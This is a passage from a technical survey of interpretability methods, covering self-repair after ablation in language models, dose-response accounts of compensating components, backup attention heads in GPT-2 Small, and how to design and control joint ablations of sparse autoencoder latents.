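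| Share of name movers' output removed | Logit difference | Relative size of backups' output | Further loss from ablating a backup | Further loss from ablating a random head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 1.000 | 0.047 | −0.004 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 1.038 | 0.062 | −0.009 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 1.077 | 0.076 | −0.014 |
| 75% | 2.398 | 1.114 | 0.090 | −0.019 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 1.150 | 0.104 | −0.023 |

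Both measures of the backups rise by nearly the same amount at every step, so on average there is no sign of a threshold. The backups already had some effect while the name movers were intact: ablating one backup lowered the logit difference by 0.047, and the eight together directly contributed 0.57 to it. That direct contribution rose to 1.68 after the name movers were fully removed.

Compensation was close to proportional to the amount removed, although the logit difference makes it look much stronger toward the end. The logit difference fell by 0.081 over the first quarter of the removal and by only 0.041 over the last. The name movers directly supply about 2.5 of the logit difference, so each quarter of the removal takes away about 0.63. Compensation therefore restored about 0.55 in the first quarter and 0.59 in the last. When compensation is nearly complete, a slight change in it makes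 a large relative change in the small loss that remains. The same could happen with latents whose total effect is much smaller than their direct effect.

### Ahmad and colleagues' dose account

Ahmad and colleagues developed the graded test into a general account of self-repair. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B whether factual statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute it asserted, and kept the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, 478 to 598 per model. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the *core*, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

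They measure the strength of an intervention on the core by comparing it with the difference between the two prompts in a pair. Let a core neuron have activation $a$ on the prompt under study and $a'$ on its partner. With $m = (a + a')/2$ as the midpoint and $\Delta = a' - a$ as the contrast, setting the activation to $v$ gives a *dose* of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The dose is +1 when the neuron keeps its own value, −1 when it takes its value from the other prompt, and 0 at the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes the two prompts. Zero ablation can produce any dose. If a neuron's activation is 6 on one prompt and 2 on the other, setting it to zero on the first gives a dose of −2, which is past its value on the other prompt.

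The experiment then nests a second intervention inside the first, to measure how much a later direction $r$ contributes while the core is at a given dose:

1. Set the core to dose $\lambda$ and record the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's.
2. Run the partner prompt with its core at the same dose, calculated from the partner's own side, and record the activation of $r$.
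3. Return to the first prompt, still at dose $\lambda$, give $r$ the activation recorded on the partner, and record the margin again.

The contribution $E_r(\lambda)$ is the first margin minus the second. It is positive when $r$ supports the correct verdict, and it includes anything $r$ does through components after it. Ahmad and colleagues found that for most directions it followed a straight line between doses of +1 and −1:

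$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the core's signal acts on the verdict through $r$. A direction with a negative slope is called a *counterweight*, and one with a positive slope is called a *relay*. For example, a counterweight in layer 31 of Mistral has an intercept of −0.40 and a slope of −0.40 on true statements. The line gives a contribution of −0.80 in the intact model, −0.40 at the midpoint and about zero when the core takes its partner's value. If we compared only the two ends, the component would appear to restore 0.80 to the margin.

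Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions downstream of the cores: single neurons, single output channels of attention heads, and directions obtained by factorising weight matrices. Using only the weights, they selected directions that promote or suppress words for truth or falsity in some language. Sixty-eight had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff.

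They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, with one slope for both kinds of statement but separate intercepts for true and false ones. They then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines' median error was 9% of each direction's range, and they explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is smooth, but weaker evidence that it is linear. Joining the neighbouring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the line's weighted squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. The curvature is real but slight, since a quadratic term typically changed the slope by 0.6% to 2.5%. Past −1, most of the responses level off and the line no longer fits.

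The lines also describe averages over hundreds of pairs, so the objection to the averages for GPT-2's backups applies here too. A direction that switched at different doses on different prompts could pass this test.

The correlation between weights and response size, described earlier, is part of the argument that the coupling exists before any ablation. But alignment in the weights predicts only the size of a slope, not its sign, and it ignores effects that pass through attention patterns. It also tracks a direction's contribution in the intact model about as closely as it tracks the slope, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

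### The same test on the name-moving heads

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 Small, where other researchers had already chosen the task and labelled the heads. They moved the outputs of the two layer-9 name movers towards their values on the same sentence with the names swapped. Seven of the ten documented heads in the next two layers responded linearly, all with negative slopes.

The copy-suppression head in layer 10 had the steepest slope, −0.886, compared with −0.127 for the steepest backup name mover. Heads with steeper slopes tended to have query weights that aligned more closely with what the name movers write (a rank correlation of 0.82), but key and value weights showed no such relationship. McDougall and colleagues had also found that name movers influence backup heads through the backup heads' queries.

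Two of the remaining three heads had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The contribution of the third, a negative name mover in layer 11, fell and then rose as the dose changed. This head received the name movers' output largely through the copy-suppression head, whose response was curved. When Ahmad and colleagues also set the copy-suppression head to its value on the partner prompt, the layer-11 head's response became nearly linear. A curve in one component's response can therefore come from an intermediate component, so freezing likely intermediaries is a sensible check before calling any component a switch.

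The count of seven depends somewhat on the method. When the intact run was left out of the fit, two of the seven heads no longer had reliable slopes, while a head in layer 8, which the intervention cannot reach, now had one. With the reference method used for the four larger models, all ten heads had reliable slopes, but the lines predicted results at new doses less well.

### Doses for latents

The dose formula needs only one number with a value on each of two prompts, and a latent's activation is such a number. Applying it to latents is an extension by argument, since Ahmad and colleagues tested no SAEs. For a latent with activation $f$ on the prompt and $f'$ at the matching position of its partner, replacing the activation with $c$ gives

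$$\lambda = \frac{f + f' - 2c}{f' - f}$$

A natural partner for "In Turkey, people commonly speak" is "In France, people commonly speak". A latent that fires only on Turkey is off in the partner, so $f' = 0$ and multiplying its activation by $s$ gives a dose of $2s - 1$. Zero ablation therefore gives a dose of −1, and lowering $s$ from 1 to 0 covers the range between the two prompts. The relationship between $s$ and dose is different for a latent that is active in both prompts.

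| Fraction $s$ of the activation kept | Partner at zero | Partner at half the activation | Partner at 80% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.75 | +0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −2 | −6.5 |
| 0 | −1 | −3 | −9 |

In the middle column, zero ablation falls at −3, outside the range in which the linear law held for neurons. A response that levels off there is not evidence against the law, so most of the steps should lie between the latent's own activation and its partner's. If the two activations are equal, the latent doesn't distinguish the prompts and has no dose, so the only available scale is the plain fraction $s$. If the partner's activation is higher, zeroing the latent moves it away from the partner's value.

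A dose of −3 may also be less extreme for a latent than for a neuron. A sparse latent is zero on most text, so an activation of zero is ordinary, though it may be unusual on the kind of prompt where the latent normally fires.

Repeating the nested experiment with latents would require intervening on both prompts. At a dose of −1, the Turkey latent is zero in the sentence about Turkey and has its usual activation in the sentence about France. Ordinary zero ablation changes only the first sentence, because the latent is already off in the second, so the doses are −1 and +1 respectively. In the linear model of Ahmad and colleagues, the readout depends on the average of the two doses, which is zero here. The experiment would therefore return $\text{own}_r$, as if the latent were at its midpoint, instead of the contribution at −1.

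### What the replacement value changes

As noted earlier, mean and resample ablation nearly always delete a sparse latent when the replacement values come from general text. But when the values come from a balanced set of task prompts, half of which activate the latent, the mean is about half of the latent's usual activation, so mean ablation is closer to a half-strength ablation. If a study reports only "mean ablation", readers can't tell which of the two it performed.

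Even with a balanced average, the dose varies from prompt to prompt. Because the formula divides by the contrast, pairs with a small contrast get large doses, up to 5.1 in absolute value in the experiments with true and false statements. In GPT-2 Small, mean ablation gave one of the layer-9 name movers a dose outside the range from +1 to −1 on 40% of pairs, but did so for the other on only 8%.

Resampling a sparse latent from balanced task prompts returns zero about half the time and another active value, often close to the original, the rest of the time. The average result therefore mixes full ablations with changes that are often small. Drawing only from the latent's active values avoids the zeros, but instead tests whether the latent's exact strength matters once it is active. Recording the value drawn for every token would let the experimenter plot each response against the size of the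 change in the latent, instead of treating the variation as noise.

For attention heads, the replacement value seems to matter less if the aim is only to identify which components respond to the ablation. Gong and colleagues recovered GPT-2's backup heads about equally well with zeros, means, resampled outputs and random noise. The size of the response depends more on the replacement value.

Zeroing one latent can also cause damage unrelated to the concept it supposedly tracks. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few activations are so large that a single direction accounts for most of the variance in the middle layers. SAEs that allow a fixed number of active latents tend to rebuild this direction from several latents, each pointing only partly along it. The parts that point elsewhere cancel one another. Removing one latent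 disrupts this cancellation, so the model receives a vector its normal computation would not have produced.

To test this, Delisle and Tan took the 50 latents whose ablation raised the model's loss most and removed only the part of each latent's vector outside the dominant direction. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average loss increase. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, so these large effects were mostly specific to one dictionary. Delisle and Tan ablated latents within the SAE's reconstruction, without the error term, but the cleaner procedure, which keeps that term, removes the same vector.

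A graded ablation won't expose this problem, because removing a tenth of such a latent disrupts a tenth of the cancellation, so the plot looks smooth. Repeating their split of the latent's vector will expose it. These latents make up only about 1% of each dictionary. The Gemma 2 models, which many of the latents in this literature come from, were the least affected. In those models, 87% to 92% of the 50 most damaging latents recurred in another SAE.

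### Standing opposition or recruited backups

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has one explanation, a coupling that exists before any ablation. Rushing and Nanda had concluded that a single clear mechanism was unlikely because repair varied so much between heads and tokens. Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant components that take over after a failure.

Some of this disagreement is about words. A negative slope means that a component contributes more as the core's signal weakens, not that it opposes the answer in the intact model. GPT-2's backup name movers collectively support the correct name before ablation and support it more afterwards, yet the ones that follow the law count as counterweights.

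A Mistral neuron in layer 24 is an even clearer case. Its intercept is 0.095 and its slope is −0.093, so the fitted line puts its contribution at 0.002 in the intact model and 0.188 at a dose of −1. Ahmad and colleagues class it as a counterweight, but it behaves like the proportional backup in the first table, contributing almost nothing at first and helping more as the core fails. Their data therefore support a standing *coupling* in more cases than they support standing *opposition*. The difference matters for an ablated latent because only a responder that opposed the answer would have kept part of the latent's direct effect from reaching the output.

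The near-linear responses suggest that backups in these two tasks don't usually stay inactive until most of the signal has gone. A backup could still be dormant while the primary component is intact. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone, but none of those measurements involves changing the primary component. Weakening the primary slightly would reveal a backup that responds in proportion, but would miss one that responds only after a larger loss of signal.

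The dose account could also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. They resampled each head's output from unrelated text, so the dose would differ on every token, and a component with a fixed slope would appear to repair different amounts. One of their results fits this account. The head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less when it received its own output did so in proportion to that output's strength. It is unknown whether controlling the dose would remove much of the noise on ordinary text, partly because ordinary text doesn't come with partner prompts.

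Even so, the evidence doesn't fully support the claim of a single explanation. Normalization offsets deletions by arithmetic, without any component having a learned slope, and the audit that found little of this effect examined swaps rather than deletions. The main experiments cover one task with two possible answers, read at one token position. The directions were chosen for their legible vocabulary, and a different selection might contain more relays, more switches or more directions that don't respond.

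Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model and activates only under ablation. If an experimenter gradually removed a latent's activation, such a component would show no change on individual prompts during the first half of the removal, then begin to contribute during the second half.

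## Ablating latents and components in groups

If a backup stays inactive until the latent it replaces is almost entirely removed, an experimenter can detect it by ablating both in the same forward pass. Ablating the latent alone may leave the answer's logit unchanged, while ablating both lowers it by the latent's full contribution. Such *joint ablations* test whether the effect of removing one unit depends on another unit still being present. The most detailed ones involve attention heads. Several studies have also ablated groups of latents, but usually without the measurements needed to tell whether a later component compensated or a second latent in the same layer already carried the same information.

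### Comparing the joint effect with the sum

Let $L(M)$ be how far the answer's logit falls when the experimenter removes the set of units $M$, so that a positive number means damage. The *interaction* between units 1 and 2 is

$$I_{12} = L(1,2) - L(1) - L(2)$$

The interaction is zero when the two effects are additive. Suppose a later neuron reads two latents and adds 3 to the answer's logit whenever at least one of them is active. If both are active, removing either one alone leaves the logit unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 3, so the interaction is 3. An experimenter who ablated only single latents would conclude that neither mattered.

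Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement an OR gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They contrast it with an AND gate, where the neuron needs both inputs, and an ADDER gate, where each input contributes its own share. The table shows all three gates for a total contribution of 3, with the two latents interchangeable.

| Gate | Drop from removing latent 1 | Drop from removing both | Interaction | Gain from restoring latent 1 after removing both |
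|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 3 | +3 | 3 |
| AND | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| ADDER | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

If every later component and the final normalization scale are frozen, the effects of ablating two latents in the same layer add exactly, because the ablation subtracts two fixed vectors. Any interaction in the logits therefore arises downstream of the latents.

Other outcome measures can show an interaction even when the latents' effects on the logits add up. Suppose the correct answer leads its rival by 2 logits and two latents each contribute 1.5 to that lead. Removing one leaves the answer ahead by 0.5, and removing both puts it behind by 1. Accuracy therefore stays at 100% when either latent is removed but falls to 0% when both are, which looks like an OR gate. KL divergence can also mislead because, for small changes, it grows with the square of the change in the logits. If removing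 either of two latents shifts the logits by the same small amount, removing both produces about four times the divergence of removing one, instead of twice.

Groups of three or more can have interactions that no pair reveals. If any one of three latents is enough for the neuron, every single ablation and every pair costs nothing, and only removing all three costs 3. The three-way interaction is what remains after subtracting the single effects and the pairwise interactions:

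$$I_{123} = L(1,2,3) - L(1,2) - L(1,3) - L(2,3) + L(1) + L(2) + L(3)$$

Continuing in this way splits the effect of removing any set into one term for each of its non-empty subsets. Eleven units give 2,047 terms, so in practice experimenters measure sums of terms.

### Removing a unit and restoring it

The last column of the table suggests a way to find an OR gate with less computation. When both latents are ablated, restoring either one recovers the full 3 logits. Chen and colleagues prove a general version for idealised AND, OR and ADDER gates. Searching by removal can miss inputs only to OR gates, and searching by restoration can miss inputs only to AND gates. They therefore run both searches and assign a connection to an AND gate if only removal finds it, an OR gate if only restoration finds it, and an ADDER gate if both do. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined several backup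 paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined different functions that the task needed. They study larger components, such as heads and MLPs, but the logic doesn't depend on the size of the component.

In the table, the gain from restoring a latent minus the drop from removing it equals the interaction. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the same difference runs through *activation patching*, the common method of replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt. Patching one component from an altered prompt into the normal run measures removal. Patching it from the normal prompt into the altered run measures restoration. The two results differ by

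$$\text{removal} - \text{restoration} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is how much the component's output differs between the prompts, $\delta_B$ is how much everything that bypasses the component differs, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the outcome as a function of the residual stream. OR-like redundancy makes the interaction negative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that such negative interactions are why GPT-2 Small's backup name movers score low when removed one at a time.

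The choice of altered prompt matters because both $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ depend on it. In the task with two names, removal and restoration ranked GPT-2 Small's heads nearly the same when the names were swapped, with a rank correlation of 0.919. Replacing the names with unrelated ones lowered the correlation to 0.509, and in GPT-2 Medium it was only 0.15. Restoration also underrates some heads. Those that detect a repeated word or attend to the previous token score close to zero, because restoring one of them does little while the heads that work with it are still missing.

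To restore a latent, the experimenter runs the altered prompt and adds the latent's decoder direction, multiplied by its normal activation minus its altered activation. This still misses a backup latent that is off in the normal run, because the value to restore is zero. To find such a backup, the experimenter has to remove the first latent and see which others become active.

### Conditional co-ablation

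Gong and colleagues developed a method for finding backups of a unit or set of units that the experimenter has already identified. They call it *conditional co-ablation*. For each candidate $u$, they measure how much removing it changes the logits in the intact model, and how much removing it changes them once the primary set $\mathcal{S}$ is gone. Write $\delta z_u$ and $\delta z_{u|\mathcal{S}}$ for these two vectors of logit changes. The score is the growth in their size:

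$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|\mathcal{S}}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar v)^2$$

where $p_t$ is the intact model's probability for token $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average of $v$ under those probabilities. $\mathcal{E}$ is therefore the variance of the logit changes, weighted towards tokens the model considers likely, and averaged over prompts. A shift common to all tokens drops out. Because the changes are squared, the score reflects how much a candidate's influence grew and not whether the candidate helps the right answer, so a head that became more harmful would also rank high.

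Their proof that a perfectly dormant backup can look irrelevant in the intact model, mentioned earlier, rests on a small construction. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing, let $a$ be a backup's activation, normally 1, and let the logits be

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,a\,\big]\, w$$

With the primary set present, the bracket equals 1 for any $a$, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the derivative with respect to $a$, $(1-q)w$, is zero. A useless component with the same activation would give the same two results. After the primary set is removed, the bracket equals $a$, so ablating the backup removes $w$ entirely, while ablating the useless component still changes nothing.

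Gong and colleagues also prove that the change in a candidate's effect is exactly the sum of all its interactions with the primary set. With the three name movers numbered 1 to 3, that sum is

$$I_{u1} + I_{u2} + I_{u3} + I_{u12} + I_{u13} + I_{u23} + I_{u123}$$

Two ablations per candidate measure the total without computing each term. The terms can cancel, so a change near zero doesn't prove that there are no interactions.

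### What joint ablation found in GPT-2 Small

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name movers and their eight documented backups. The table compares the effects of removing heads separately and together on the logit difference between the two names, which is 2.57 before any removal.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate drops | Drop from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
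| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

There is almost no interaction within each group, but a large one between the groups. Removing the eight backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30 in the intact model and by 1.02 once the name movers are gone. The effects of removing a random set of eleven heads were roughly additive. Removing all eleven name movers and backups still leaves about half the logit difference, and the right name still gets the higher logit on 71% of prompts, so the answer also has support outside these heads.

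The direct contributions support the same conclusion. Removing the name movers takes away 2.52 of direct support, but the logit difference falls only from 2.57 to 2.29. As described earlier, the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68, which makes up 1.11 of the loss. The direct contribution of the remaining 133 heads rises from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.16. Heads outside the documented set therefore supply slightly more of the recovery than the documented backups. Some of their gain probably comes from weaker copy suppression, an effect McDougall and colleagues had described.

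As mentioned earlier, the score ranked a documented backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best conventional score from the intact model, which was gradient-based. Ranking heads by their ablation effect after the name movers were removed, without subtracting their effect before, reached 75.8%. The score was less accurate at the top of its ranking, with four of the eight backups among the first eight heads and about six among the first twenty.

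One result complicates the claim that backups can't be identified from the intact model. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads, without ablating anything, by how closely the size of each head's output tracked the size of the name movers' outputs across prompts. This ranking placed backups above other heads 93% of the time. Their proof doesn't cover such correlations between units because it applies only to information about one unit at a time.

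Gong and colleagues checked that the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to the amount of damage. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far their removal moved the output. When these sets were used as the primary set, backups scored higher than other heads only about 40% of the time on new prompts, which is worse than chance.

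They then removed the name movers and froze different groups of eight heads at their intact outputs. Freezing the documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads with the highest scores lowered it by 0.90, and freezing random groups lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. But a large drop doesn't guarantee that the experimenter has found the right heads. Freezing the eight heads chosen by the gradient-based score lowered the logit difference by 1.36, although none of them were documented backups.

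Evidence from other settings is weaker. Across four kinds of primary head and three prompt formats, the score correlated positively with how much repair each head carried in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models on repeated sequences, removing four heads central to that task together with ten heads selected by the score. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four heads with ten random ones, on average 6.7 times as much across model families. Heads selected by the gradient-based score from the intact model did 6.9 times as much, so the advantage seen in GPT-2 Small did not carry over to this test.

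None of these studies used conditional co-ablation to find backups of a latent. The formula applies to any units an experimenter can remove, so the primary set could be one latent and the candidates could be later heads, later latents or other latents in the same layer. A high score for latents in the same layer would not indicate self-repair, though.

### Parallel latents and later backups

Two latents in the same SAE cannot compensate for each other in the sense used here. The SAE computes all its activations from the same vector, and the edit then subtracts one latent's contribution from that vector, leaving the other latents' contributions unchanged. If the experimenter passes the edited vector through the SAE again, another latent may appear to become stronger, especially in an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents active. This happens because the SAE is describing a different vector,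 not because the model has responded to the ablation.

Latents in one layer can still be redundant. One cause is *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary divides a concept among several narrower latents. If two of them fire on the same token, either one may give a later neuron enough input. Another cause is *absorption*, in which a general latent stays off on inputs where a more specific latent includes its information. For example, a latent for "country" might not fire on "Turkey" because the Turkey latent's direction includes what "country" would have added. Ablating the "country" latent on that input does nothing, since its activation is already zero.

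In a hypothetical case where latent A adds 3 logits of support for the answer through a later component, the experimenter can tell the two kinds of redundancy apart only by examining the later components.

| Measurement | Latent B in the same layer carries the same information | A later head is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the component that reads A, before and after removing A | 3, then 3 | 3, then 0 |
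| Contribution of the backup head, before and after removing A | no such head | 0, then 3 |
| Drop from removing A | 0 | 0 |
| Drop from removing A with the backup head frozen | not applicable | 3 |
| Drop from removing A and its partner | 3 | 3 |

Joint ablation gives the same answer in both columns. To separate them, the experimenter has to ablate A alone and check whether any later component changed in a way that offset the loss, then freeze that component. For the parallel case there is also a direct check in the intact model. Multiplying each active latent's vector by the later neuron's input weights shows how much of the neuron's input each latent supplies, and therefore whether the neuron would still be strongly active without A. (The neuron's input normalization has to stay at its clean scale for this sum to work.)

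Real cases will often be mixed, as in Gong and colleagues' benchmark, where the documented backups are in layers 9 to 11 and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. A backup in layer 9 runs in parallel with the earliest name movers and before the last one, so its output cannot change when they are ablated. If removing the backup does more damage after they are ablated than before, that is because something later in the model depends on it more.

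### Published ablations of latents

The name movers' task has also been used to test latents. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a small SAE, with 1,024 latents, on GPT-2 Small's residual stream at layer 9, at the last token of the task's prompts. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, at least one latent fired strongly when that name was the correct answer and weakly when it was the repeated name. Ablating one such latent lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average on prompts where its name was the answer, and hardly changed it on other prompts. Ablating the fifteen most selective latents together lowered the average logit difference only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still got 98.4% of prompts right. Munigety concluded that the model has redundant pathways for the task.

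A simpler explanation is that the latents affect different prompts. Each of the ten most selective latents prefers a different name, so on any one prompt the experiment probably removed a single matching latent and up to nine that had little to do with the answer. Their separate effects average 0.65. If each of the 16 names is the answer equally often, one of the ten should matter on ten sixteenths of the prompts, giving an expected fall of 0.41, close to the actual fall of 0.39. The effects therefore added up across different prompts, with no sign that one latent had been compensating for another. Accuracy was also 98.4% after removing just one latent, so it is a poor measure of an ablation's effect when the starting margin is nearly 4 logits.

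A test of redundancy would remove every latent that carries the *same* name. It would also need to measure the direct effect, because the backup heads in layers 10 and 11 come after this SAE and may already have reduced the drop of 0.67. Munigety found that when he reworded the prompts, the latents fired nearly as strongly but their ablation effects fell by about half. More compensation under the new wording could explain this, as could less reliance on those latents.

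In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) got much larger effects by removing latents in groups. They used SAEs on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and selected latents that were active on at least 90% of a task's prompts. In one task, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of trigger words, and the model has to give the right label for a new list that contains one of the sets. Removing nine latents at the last token lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar firing rates and average activations left accuracy at 93.6%, averaged over 20 draws. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so imperfect reconstruction cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

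This is good evidence that the nine latents together carried something the task needed. It also limits how much the model can have compensated, because the drop occurred even though 13 later layers still had access to the earlier tokens. But Hoang and colleagues ablated the latents as a group for this test, and they point out that the result doesn't show that each one is necessary. Without the nine individual effects, we can't compare their sum with the group's effect. One latent might account for most of the drop, all nine might contribute part of the margin, or several might back one another up. Measuring the logits after ablating each latent alone and all nine together would distinguish these possibilities, and freezing later components would then show whether any backup was parallel or downstream.

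The result also depends on the dictionary. On the same task, the same selection rule picked 25 latents from an SAE with a different sparsity method, and removing all of them left accuracy at 76.5%. Both experiments used the same model, but the dictionaries divided up the layer differently and different latents passed the selection. A small group effect in one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model itself has a backup.

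Some latents have no ablation effect because they are inactive on the inputs being tested. Ablating such a latent subtracts a zero vector, so later components have nothing to compensate for. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) looked for latents whose decoder direction matched a known concept and called them "causally inert" if they never fired when the concept was present. In a toy model with a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 best matches were inert in the first run. Most of them would not have passed Bal's usual threshold for a match, and in a later run 3 of the 18 that did pass were inert. In GPT-2 Small, 7 of 83 concepts had a match above a looser threshold, and one of those seven latents was inert.

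Bal traced the most exact of these mismatches to how the toy model stored two concepts, as opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned one latent for that line. The latent fired for one concept and never for the other, although its direction matched both almost perfectly if the sign was ignored. Bal removed latents one at a time and did not test interactions among several active latents. But his work suggests a quick first step for any group ablation, which is to confirm that every latent in the group fires on the prompts.

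Ablating a single latent can have a small effect even without self-repair. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on the last feature stage of an aircraft image classifier, just before the model averages over the image and assigns a class. This leaves almost no later computation that could compensate for an ablation. Removing one of eight selected latents everywhere in the image lowered the correct class's logit by 0.098 on average and never changed the predicted class. This small effect must mostly reflect how little the latent contributed. Blurring a patch of the image where the latent fired, together with the surrounding patches, lowered the logit by 4.5 and changed the prediction in 22% of cases. The blurring presumably weakened many latents at once.

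Groups of latents can also have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports this for a model trained on gene activity in cells. For all 20 tested pairs of latents from the same biological pathway, the joint effect on later latents was below the sum. The median "redundancy ratio", apparently the joint effect divided by the sum, was 0.74. The paper then extends the test to eight groups of three.

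The word "redundancy" is confusing here, because an OR gate or a backup makes the joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects. A smaller joint effect can mean that the two ablations do overlapping damage, as in an AND gate or when both latents feed the same later process. It can also come from measuring the sizes of effects and ignoring their signs. If one ablation raises a later latent by 2 and the other lowers it by 2, the sizes sum to 4, but the joint effect is zero, which is exactly the sum of the signed effects.

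Sometimes latents overlap only in the autoencoder's dictionary. Delisle and Tan described latents that jointly rebuild one dominant direction while their parts in other directions cancel. Suppose two such latents write (5, 1) and (5, −1). Removing either changes the second coordinate of their sum, but removing both does not, so the joint damage can be smaller than the sum of the individual damages for geometric reasons alone. In GPT-2, their 50 most damaging latents raised the loss by a total of 4.83 nats per prediction when removed one at a time, whereas removing a cluster of 455 latents together raised it by 2.39. They selected the two groups differently, so the comparison suggests an interaction but doesn't measure it.

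A study of refusal presented at AAAI-26 also reported redundant latents. So there is plenty of evidence that latents overlap or matter mainly in groups. But attributing the overlap to self-repair would require measuring the latents' separate and joint effects and freezing later components, all on the same prompts, and none of the latent ablations described here does this.

### Choosing the groups

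A reasonable starting group contains the latent under study and any others that could carry the same information on the same prompts. Likely candidates have similar decoder directions or activate together with the latent, since co-activation worked well for finding backup heads in GPT-2 Small. To find possible backups in later layers, the experimenter can ablate the latent under study and list later latents whose activation rises, including any that were off before. A latent's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance. Among Munigety's ten latents, those that distinguished most sharply between a name as the answer and the same name as the repeated name tended to have the smallest ablation effects, with a correlation of −0.56.

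The group should exclude unrelated units. Gong and colleagues added unrelated heads to the three name movers and repeated their search for backups. The chance of ranking a backup above another head fell from 94% to 92% with one extra head and to 74% with four. Using only one name mover still gave 94%, so for this purpose it is better to leave out some relevant heads than to include unrelated ones. Ablating a bigger group doesn't always do more damage either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small with their outputs on prompts with unrelated names, and the logit difference fell less than when they did this only to the 26 heads of the known circuit. Some of the other heads evidently reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

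When the group spans several layers, the code must measure each later latent's activation after the earlier ablations and remove that amount. Suppose a later latent's activation rises from 2 in the clean run to 5 after the first latent is removed. A true joint ablation removes all 5. Subtracting the clean contribution removes only 2 and leaves the whole response of 3 in place. Setting the activation to 2 removes only the response, which is the freezing test. Subtracting the clean contribution can also remove too much, because the first latent's vector stays in the residual stream and a later SAE may represent it again with another latent. If that later latent falls from 2 to 0 when the first is removed, subtracting its clean contribution would remove the same information twice.

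### Matching the controls

Random latents are a weak control because most latents in a large dictionary are off on any given token. In Sharma's experiment, removing random latents changed the correct class's logit by 0.000 on average. Hoang and colleagues' controls, matched for number, firing rate and average activation, are much more informative. Across 20 draws of these controls, the results had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points on the task above.

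Matching controls on the prompts being tested is better still, because two latents with the same average activation over a task can differ widely on one prompt, and the length of the vector removed depends on the activation there. For a group, the relevant length is that of the *summed* vector, since ten similar directions add up to a much larger edit than ten unrelated ones. The strictest control follows Gong and colleagues and also matches the drop in the logit. If an unrelated group lowers the logit just as far but leaves the candidate backup's importance unchanged, the backup is responding to the particular information that was lost.

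The experimenter should select the group on some prompts and measure the interaction on others, because the pair with the largest interaction among thousands will rank first partly by chance. The experimenter should also check the results for individual prompts, because Hoang and colleagues found that the effect of removing a latent rarely points in one consistent direction across contexts. Two latents could act as an OR gate on half the prompts and as an AND gate on the other half, which would make the average interaction zero.

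### The cost of searching pairs

A dictionary of 65,536 latents contains about 2.1 billion pairs. Searching only the latents that are active on the prompt leaves far fewer. Munigety's SAE had about 87 active latents per prompt, which form 3,741 pairs. Testing every pair is feasible for one prompt but takes a lot of compute for thousands, and the same 87 latents form 105,995 groups of three.

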